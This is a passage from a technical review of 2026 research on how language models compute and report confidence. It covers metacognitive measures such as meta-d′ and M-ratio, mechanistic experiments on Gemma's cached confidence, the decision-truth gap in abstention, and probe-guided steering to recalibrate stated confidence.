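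That defence is fair, but it limits the test. If a missing X can always mean that the experimenter chose the wrong $\Delta$, the test is informative only where someone can specify the evidence in advance, which excludes most of what people ask language models. Confident errors on clear images can also have a simpler cause. If a model misunderstands the question or counts in the wrong way, a sharper picture gives it stronger evidence for the wrong answer. The equation does not account for this, because it assumes that the evidence always points towards the truth and only noise leads away from it. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text would break the pattern for the same reason.

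In 2018, William Adler and Wei Ji Ma showed more generally that the folded X is neither necessary nor sufficient for concluding that people and animals compute confidence by Bayes' theorem. Researchers were using the pattern to argue for that conclusion at the time.

Even an ideal reasoner's confidence in its errors can fail to fall as the evidence gets stronger if the categories overlap. Suppose someone has to guess a stranger's sex from height alone. A very tall woman will lead even a perfect Bayesian to answer "man" with great confidence, and the taller she is, the more confident the error will be. Adler and Ma found that confidence in errors is guaranteed to fall only if the categories don't overlap, or if the noise is large enough to hide the effect of the overlap.

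The X pattern isn't sufficient, because other rules also produce it. The table of means above uses $|d|$ itself, which isn't a probability, and still shows the X. Any quantity that rises with $|d|$ would produce the same pattern.

Kumaran and colleagues answer the first half of the objection and concede the second. Their visual tasks have a sharp boundary (one patch has the higher contrast or the other does), so the categories don't overlap and a Bayesian would show the pattern. But they accept that they can't tell from their results whether LD behaves like a probability of being right or only like raw evidence. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change how noisy the evidence is while keeping its strength fixed, which their experiments didn't do. Suppose that $\Delta$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that the observed $d$ is 1. If the noise also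 has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of being right is 76%. If the noise is twice as large, the same $d$ gives only a 59% chance. A Bayesian's confidence would drop, while a system that reports raw evidence would stay equally confident.

So LD carries the information that a sound confidence report would need, at least on simple choices. This doesn't show that a model uses that information when it states its confidence as a number, and Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence can diverge from answer logits.

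### Separating monitoring from skill

The same theory supplies a measure that does work on stated confidence and addresses a weakness of AUROC, which depends on how good a model is at the task as well as on how good its confidence is. For example, if three ideal reporters follow the equation above, always use $|d|$ as their confidence, and are right 69%, 84% and 93% of the time, their AUROCs are 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. All three monitor themselves equally well, but the more accurate ones have higher AUROCs because they have more clear-cut evidence to report.

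Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta d prime"). It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of things apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. $H$ is the share of positive sentences that it labels positive, and $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, then $z(H)$ is about 1 and $z(F)$ is about −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

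Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher observed. To find it, the researcher counts how often each rating goes with right and with wrong answers, and then searches for the ideal observer whose ratings fit those counts best. Because it is in the same units as d′, the two can be divided:

$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

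An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the answers. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, computed the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged sentences one at a time and stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The three tasks were to label a sentence's sentiment, to say whether it came from speech or writing, and to detect whether someone had removed a "the" from it. With 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All were clearly below 1, so by this measure the models' ratings reflected most but not all of the evidence behind their answers.

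The correction changed some of the conclusions. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly from task to task while the M-ratio did not, so the apparent changes in self-monitoring were changes in skill. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio, because DeepSeek's task was much easier for it. But the M-ratio assumes normally distributed evidence, and Servajean and Servajean note recent work showing that it isn't fully independent of skill or of a general tendency to give high ratings.

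The M-ratio also requires a choice between two options. Open-ended questions, such as trivia, don't provide two options from which to compute d′, so the obvious substitute is to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli reported M-ratios of this kind in an earlier version of the paper and has withdrawn them.

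The replacement borrows from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain an observer is about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. The numerator is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A value of 0.30 means that confidence removes 30% of it. Cacioli applied this measure to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, so these results also concern an internal signal. On trivia questions, the values ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama and 17 for Gemma. Plain AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, so the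 new measure made no practical difference in this sample.

Cacioli's most striking result did not hold up after a marking error was partly fixed. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking across the four models. A check against human judgement showed that the marking program had rejected correct answers when they were part of a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the partial fix, the measured accuracy of Mistral, the wordiest model, rose by 13 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third. The inverse ranking weakened on trivia and disappeared on a second set of questions.

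Errors in the same marking program also undermine a comparison published in March in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli rated Mistral as better than the instruction-tuned Llama 3 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and argued that correct answers marked wrong would not affect the ranking. With the corrected marks, Llama ranks higher, with an AUROC of 0.83 against Mistral's 0.79. Human judges found that 18.4% of the answers the repaired program still rejects are correct, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

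## How a model computes the confidence it states

When a model states "90%" confidence, it may have assessed its answer only when asked, or it may have done so while answering and retrieved that assessment later. In either case, the number could express the probability the model assigned to its answer, or it could draw on other information.

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about people and animals. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal as the choice, as in the theory behind the folded X. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the choice using partly different information. The accounts differ on whether someone can notice their own mistakes, because whatever corrupts a shared signal corrupts both the answer and the confidence, whereas a separate evaluation can show that a finished answer looks wrong. In a purely first-order account of a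 language model, stated confidence is a readout of token probabilities.

### Before or after the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated both questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose activations researchers can read and change. Gemma first answered trivia questions. The experimenters then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to rate its confidence using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:" and the model had to give its rating immediately, without reasoning. It got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

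The order of the text makes the test possible. In a model of this kind, the activations at each token depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The line break after the answer comes before the instruction to rate it, so the activations there cannot depend on that instruction. Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when asked, which should happen at the final colon, where it outputs the rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model stores its confidence soon after the answer and retrieves it later, so changing the activations at the line break should change the rating.

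The researchers changed Gemma's activations in several ways, starting with steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how the output changes. To find a direction for confidence, they averaged the activations over 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the later rating and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

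Patching damages a computation and then repairs one piece of it. The experimenters replaced the tokens of the answer with an average over 100 other trials, which removed the information about what the answer was. On questions where Gemma had stated high confidence, its rating dropped to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost everything, but this result is not very informative, because the model converts those activations directly into the rating.

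Noising removes the confidence information suspected to be stored at the line break but leaves the answer intact. When the experimenters replaced the activations at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence questions, some of the ratings changed, again mostly around layer 25. Noising tests whether the model needs the information at the line break to produce a rating, while patching tests whether that information is enough.

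These results could also occur if the line break stored the content of the answer rather than the confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break activations from a question with a low confidence rating and inserted them into a question with a high one, leaving the text of both unchanged. The high rating fell, and the opposite swap raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings also caused some disruption, as any foreign activations would, but the shifts towards the donor question's confidence were larger than this disruption.

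The last technique shows the route that information takes between tokens. At each token, a model uses attention to take in information from earlier tokens, and an experimenter can block attention between any two positions. This test used the shortest possible prompt and required the model to give a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
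| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as the control | none |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The model gathers information from the answer at the line break, and in later layers it retrieves that information at the final colon. It does not seem to go back to the question or the answer at the colon.

### Other routes to the rating

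None of these effects is complete. Patching the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and blocking the colon's access to it changed only about one rating in five. Blocking that connection had no effect in the original long prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon. Those tokens can probably pass the information along. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the line break, 20% of the ratings changed.

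Two other tests give a rough idea of how much information about the answer bypasses the line break. Blocking all later attention to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the line break could still attend to the answer, 40% changed. Nearly none should have changed if the line break were the only channel. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval as the dominant route rather than the only one. They add that restoring one token in one layer can't be expected to repair a computation spread over many, so the 24.3% doesn't measure the line break's full share.

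The alternatives matter more when the answer is longer. The researchers repeated most of the tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but noising it had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning also held the same information, which built up towards the end. Results for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, broadly followed the original pattern, although some swaps worked in only one direction when nearly all ratings were high.

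Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically while they answer. Their experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because the prompt opens with a notice that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, and this may be enough to start an evaluation. At the line break, Gemma had not yet processed the request for a rating, but it had processed this notice. It is reasonable to infer that Gemma stores the same information in an ordinary conversation, without such a notice, but these experiments did not test that.

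### More than answer probability

To find out what the store contains, Kumaran and colleagues first measured how well token probabilities predict the ratings. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. The six summaries together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%.

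They also intervened at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the scores for the answer's first word. If the model read its stated confidence from those scores, interventions at this token should change the rating. Steering, patching and noising there did not change it. A probe found some information about the later rating at this token, but much less than at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question after producing it.

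The evaluation they call "richer" was not better than the probabilities at identifying errors. On the same trivia questions, the average log-probability of the answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for the ratings. The additional information in the ratings may include real knowledge about the answer, but it may also include a preference for familiar topics or a general tendency to endorse whatever the model has just said.

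*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives some evidence for that last possibility. It describes a circuit (a small set of components that work together inside a model) that raises stated confidence. Within each model, the circuit was much the same across datasets. It responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct. The circuit accounts for inflated confidence but is not the whole system for estimating confidence, so the model could also have a mechanism that better distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

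### Answering, rating and committing

The extra information in stated confidence might have more to do with what the model does next than with whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a design borrowed from animal research. In the original experiments, a rat chooses left or right based on a mixture of odours, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

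The model's version has three steps, each a separate request. The model answers a question. It then sees its answer and states how confident it is. Finally, it sees the question and answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know" instead. The first two requests don't mention the third step.

Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicts two different things about the same answers: whether the model will commit to them and whether they are right. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

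$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a random answer the model commits to had higher confidence than a random answer it withholds. The AUROC for correctness compares right answers with wrong ones in the same way. For Gemma 4 31B on short factual questions, stated confidence scored 0.80 on abstention and 0.53 on correctness, which is close to chance. The answer probability scored 0.62 on abstention and 0.66 on correctness.

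The table gives the gaps for four models that answered without written reasoning. SimpleQA has short factual questions, here with four options, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions with ten options. Each model stated its confidence both as one of ten phrases and as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran rescaled the answer probability with a temperature chosen on separate questions.

| Model and questions | Stated as a phrase | Stated as a number | Answer probability |
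|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

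Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro are uninformative because it stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. In the other results, stated confidence nearly always predicted the model's decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Answer probability mostly predicted both about equally well, but it predicted one clearly better than the other for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

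The wording of the final request barely affected the pattern. The standard version included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without it, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions and found a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

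### Could abstention be just a threshold on confidence?

A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds exactly the answers it rates below 60%. Its ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If their AUROC for correctness is 0.7, the gap is 0.3, even though the ratings are only imperfect estimates of correctness.

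Kumaran recognises this and tries to rule it out by removing the part of stated confidence that answer probability can account for. This means fitting a straight line for each model and set of questions:

$$\text{stated confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{answer probability} + \varepsilon$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of stated confidence after answer probability is removed. Answer probability serves as a stand-in for the model's evidence because it was the best available indicator of correctness in these four models. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is only noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. For confidence stated as a phrase, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for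 abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from answer probability, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

The result for stated confidence fits the readiness account, but it doesn't rule out the threshold account, because noise can also predict abstention. Suppose every answer has a 50% chance of being right, but the model rates half of them 30% likely to be right and the other half 70%, regardless of which are right. If it withholds the answers it rates at 30%, the residual predicts abstention perfectly but doesn't predict correctness at all, even though the model has only estimated correctness badly and acted on the estimate. The residual would predict neither abstention nor correctness only if the noise entered when the model reported its confidence and didn't affect its decision to abstain.

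Kumaran also emphasizes that in several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with lower residual confidence were more often right. Much of this probably comes from ties. If a model gives many answers the same rating, subtracting the part predicted by answer probability ranks those answers in reverse order of answer probability, and so roughly in reverse order of accuracy. The effect is clear in Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, almost all of which were 100. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness, so reversing its ranking would give 0.21, and the residual's AUROC was 0.22. The same effect lowers the residual's score for abstention, which makes it more impressive that the phrase ratings stayed above 0.5 there in all eight cases.

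A regression that used all three signals together avoids the problem with ties. For correctness, answer probability alone contributed 42% to 87% of what the signals explained together, while the stated measures typically contributed about 2%. For abstention, the more useful of the two stated measures contributed 16% to 64%, and answer probability at most 24%. So stated confidence and the later decision whether to abstain share something that answer probability lacks and that has little to do with correctness. The data don't show whether this is readiness to commit or a misjudgement that the model makes both times.

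In the reasoning models, the contrast with answer probability is less clear. As in the folded-X tests, Kumaran usually had to cut the written reasoning off early, here at 95% of its length, to get a usable answer probability. Even then, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer probability did in four of the seven combinations that had both measures. For these models, the gap is well supported, but answer probability isn't a reliable stand-in for the evidence.

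### Readiness to commit inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations at the token just after the answer, the counterpart of the line break in Gemma 3, predict its later decision to commit or abstain. This token comes before the request to make that decision. A probe trained on these activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appeared later.

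The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, which Kumaran reads as a sign that the model represents commitment and correctness separately. But on these questions Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, the smallest difference among the eight combinations in the table above. Its decisions had so little to do with correctness that a probe predicting them would have little to do with correctness either. Still, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, while combining both stated measures with answer probability gave only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that those three measures lacked.

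To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one steering direction from the answers with the highest and lowest stated confidence and another from those with the highest and lowest answer probability. The directions overlapped, so Kumaran removed from each the part that pointed along the other:

$$w_{\text{stated only}} = w_{\text{stated}} - (w_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat{w}_{\text{prob}})\,\hat{w}_{\text{prob}}$$

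where $\hat{w}_{\text{prob}}$ is the answer-probability direction scaled to length 1. What remains is specific to stated confidence. Steering towards low confidence along this direction made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention slightly, perhaps because the model already committed to about 85% of its answers. The direction specific to answer probability also changed the abstention rate, so the decision depends on both. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

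Kumaran took the steering directions from activations just after the answer, but applied them at the end of the later request, where the model chooses between committing and abstaining. The test shows that this kind of activity can influence the decision. The model could not have carried a stored state from one step to the next, because each step was a separate request and only the text passed between them. It must have formed a similar state again when it reread its answer. Kumaran attributes both the stated confidence and the later decision to the same kind of internal state, and does not claim that stating the confidence causes the decision.

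### Causal evidence on abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had already studied abstention in more detail in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a modest gain given how often it abstained.

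The probability of GPT-4o's answer to a question in the first round predicted whether it would skip that question in the second. This probability had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, of the question's topic and wording, or of how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. GPT-4o skipped half of the questions whose answers had a probability of about 77%, and the share it skipped changed gradually above and below that level.

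The causal test used steering in Gemma 3 27B on 500 new questions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of them. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with strong low-confidence steering to 53.7% with strong high-confidence steering, as expected if the latter made the model answer questions it would otherwise have skipped.

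The experimenters then estimated that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift of probability from the option to abstain towards the real answers, and 26% from a change in policy, meaning that the model treated the same level of confidence differently. The 67% is less informative than it seems, because the model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as deciding to answer. Similarly, the steering direction, which the experimenters called a direction for confidence, is at least as much a direction for answering rather than abstaining. They built it by contrasting questions on which the best answer was far ahead of the option to abstain with questions on which it was only slightly ahead. Kumaran's later test in Gemma 4 has less of this problem, because its directions came from answers given before the model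 had the option to abstain.

In a last round, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, and the original answer probability still predicted which questions they skipped. But they did not apply the threshold literally. According to the fitted model, at a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o would abstain half the time on answers with a probability of 80%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold.

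Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was an early sign of what Kumaran later measured as the decision-truth gap. In March, Kumaran and colleagues interpreted the result as evidence that models have a second, evaluative signal that could help them detect errors. But a signal that influences decisions without identifying errors well could equally lead a model to keep wrong answers.

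### One state, two descriptions

The model's state after it answers was interpreted as a rich evaluation of the answer in the March experiments on Gemma 3, and as readiness to commit to the answer in the June experiments. These interpretations are compatible. The evidence for a rich evaluation is that the information stored in this state explains much more of the variation in stated confidence than token probabilities do. This shows that the state contains much more than token probabilities, but not whether the additional information is about the answer's correctness. The June results suggest that much of it is about whether the model will stand by its answer.

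Both fit a second-order account, which requires a separate evaluation but not an accurate one. People's evaluations show a similar weakness, because people tend to view an option more favourably after choosing it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* mentions this bias, and evidence of a similar one in language models, as a reason an evaluation made after the answer can be too high.

Results differ on whether the state that determines Gemma 3's stated confidence exists just before it answers. In the trivia task, interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. In the multiple-choice task, a probe at the equivalent token explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability. Kumaran and colleagues concluded from the multiple-choice task that both measures partly reflect a state that exists before the model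 answers. The results may differ because a model answering a multiple-choice question has already read every option by that token and can compare them, whereas a free-text answer does not yet exist. The state that determines stated confidence may form earlier when the possible answers are in the prompt. However, reading information with a probe is weaker evidence than changing the output with an intervention.

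It is still unclear whether readiness to commit differs from a poor estimate of being right. An experimenter could separate them by changing the penalty for an error while keeping the question and the answer the same. A higher penalty should make a model less ready to commit without changing its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In all of the abstention experiments, the models stated their confidence before they learned anything about abstaining or the need for caution, so the results can't show which of the two their stated confidence would track.

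## How closely stated confidence follows internal signals

A model's stated confidence helps a user only if it varies from one question to the next with whatever internal state the model draws on to rate its answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the two vary together in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models, which have had only pretraining, and fourteen were instruction-tuned models, which their developers had trained further to follow requests. On eight tasks with fixed options, such as judging grammar or answering general-knowledge questions, each model chose an option and stated its confidence from 0 to 10.

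The researchers compared stated confidence with answer probability, using correlation to measure how strongly the two were associated and distance to measure how close their values were. They measured the calibration of stated confidence with expected calibration error (ECE).

The correlation between answer probability and stated confidence across individual questions averages 0.135, so answer probability accounts for only about 2% of the variation in stated confidence. The correlation rises to 0.48 if both measures are first averaged over each combination of model, task and prompt, but this is mostly because instruction-tuned models are higher than base models on both measures. Within each group, the correlation between averages is 0.26 for base models and about zero for instruction-tuned ones. The question-level correlation is the relevant one for deciding which answers to check.

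| Average over tasks | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction-tuned models showed a slightly stronger association between stated confidence and answer probability than base models, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they did worse on the other two comparisons. Post-training pushes both measures toward the top of their scales. Instruction-tuned models' answer probabilities average about 0.88, compared with about 0.6 for base models, and their stated confidence is also concentrated near the top of its scale. This makes a low correlation harder to interpret, because if a model's answer probability is between 0.97 and 1 on nearly every question, there is little variation for its stated confidence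 to follow.

### Prompts that raise confidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to change how closely stated confidence follows internal signals in three of the models by putting a remark before the question. Some remarks insulted the model's earlier work, some called it a genius, and some were nonsense, such as an account of discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another version of the prompt asked the model to make its confidence reflect its output probabilities.

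| Added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to match probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its connection to answer probability. Criticism and nonsense had much the same effect, so the models were probably responding more to the extra sentence than to the user's attitude. Praise had a slightly larger effect. The direct request made no significant difference.

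The example answers in the prompt also affected stated confidence. When the examples showed high scores, the models mostly stated 8 to 10. When two examples had the same score, stated confidence varied less and tracked answer probability less closely than when the scores were close but different.

### A lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel between the internal signal and the text. If a model outputs "9" for many different internal states, readers can't tell those states apart from the text. In their regressions, models whose stated confidence was more spread out correlated better with answer probability but were further from it in value. A wider spread preserves more of the order of the internal signal without bringing the stated numbers closer to the answer probabilities.

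Bunching alone can't explain a correlation as low as 0.135. Suppose a model's answer probabilities are spread evenly over some range, and it states 10 for the top fifth of its answers and 9 for all the others. The correlation is still about 0.69, even though the model uses only two values on the scale. It would have to state 9 for 99% of its answers before the correlation fell to 0.17. Real models vary their reports more than that. The stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama base models had a standard deviation of more than one point out of ten. Much of the variation must therefore be noise or come from something other than answer probability, such as the readiness to commit that Kumaran found in Gemma 4.

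Stated confidence followed the internal signal more closely on trivia questions with free-text answers, where Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy as the signal. Correlations for the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. On conversational questions about a passage, most correlations were close to zero. However, the prompts for both tasks paired the example answers with random confidence scores. These examples could have led the models to give arbitrary scores, so the results may understate how well the models can report their uncertainty.

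Stated confidence can be useful even when it conveys internal uncertainty poorly. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and combined them by voting. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when votes were weighted by the model's choice of one of three confidence phrases, and 78.3% when they were weighted by its confidence score from 0 to 10.

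Stated confidence can also carry almost no information about a model's internal uncertainty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, by showing it photographs of food and asking it to choose among four dishes. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every kind of image damage. When shrinking and enlarging the images had removed most of their detail, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the average probability of the answer's tokens separated them well (AUROC 0.95). However, with 100 images per condition and 92% accuracy, those figures rest on eight errors, and some of the other comparisons rest on only one. On very dark images, accuracy fell to 22%, but stated confidence and token probability both stayed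 high. Token probability then had an AUROC of only 0.62, so the model no longer had a good internal signal to report.

### Missing, or not passed on?

A model's stated confidence may be unreliable because its activations contain no better estimate, or because they contain a good one that the model doesn't express in its text. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions.

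Researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded its success rate. They then trained a linear probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of a prompt that did not mention confidence, before the model had written anything. For the base version of Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the binned success rate. A second probe, trained on activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the confidence the model would state. On test questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in success rate, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

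A linear probe's weights define a direction. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it is miscalibrated because it fails to read out the first representation.

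The angle between a probe for confidence and a probe for accuracy is weak evidence about whether the two are related inside the model. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will have perpendicular weights but identical outputs. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees between random sets. This shows the result doesn't depend on one choice of direction, but angles between sets also fail to account for activations that vary together. When they built the directions differently, by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values, the similarity between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.26 in one of Qwen's later layers.

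### Solving and rating together

That similarity of 0.26 comes from a prompt that asked for a rating and told the model not to solve the problem. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity between the two directions was negative at every layer, falling as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that signs of effort in the activations get mistaken for engagement with the problem, which would inflate confidence on the questions the model finds hardest.

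The design of the prompt makes that explanation doubtful. The researchers told the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem step by step, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so written reasoning could not have contaminated the rating. The reversal might come from the model preparing to solve the problem, or from the different wording. The published curves also cover only one model, the base version of Qwen. The result justifies testing whether asking for an answer and a rating together distorts the rating, but it is weak evidence about prompts that ask for the rating after the answer.

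### Steering the report towards the probe

Miao and Ungar next used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To find a steering direction for stated confidence, they asked the model to rate its confidence on the same question under eleven prompts, with notes that encouraged anything from great caution to great certainty. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a direction $\hat{v}$. Each subtraction uses a single question, so the question's difficulty cancels out.

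Adding more of this direction raised stated confidence fairly steadily. For Llama on mathematics problems, the average was 18% with strong negative steering, 45% without steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A direction built from mathematics problems also worked on the other three sets of questions, although its effect in Qwen was small. Directions from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions.

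The repair has two stages. The probe first produces a target confidence $c_q$ for question $q$, which the researchers recalibrate on separate questions. They also measure the average stated confidence $g(\alpha)$ at each steering strength $\alpha$. To get the model to state $c_q$, they invert that relationship and change the activations $h$ accordingly:

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(c_q), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha_q\,\hat{v}$$

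| Mathematics problems | ECE before steering (points) | ECE after steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

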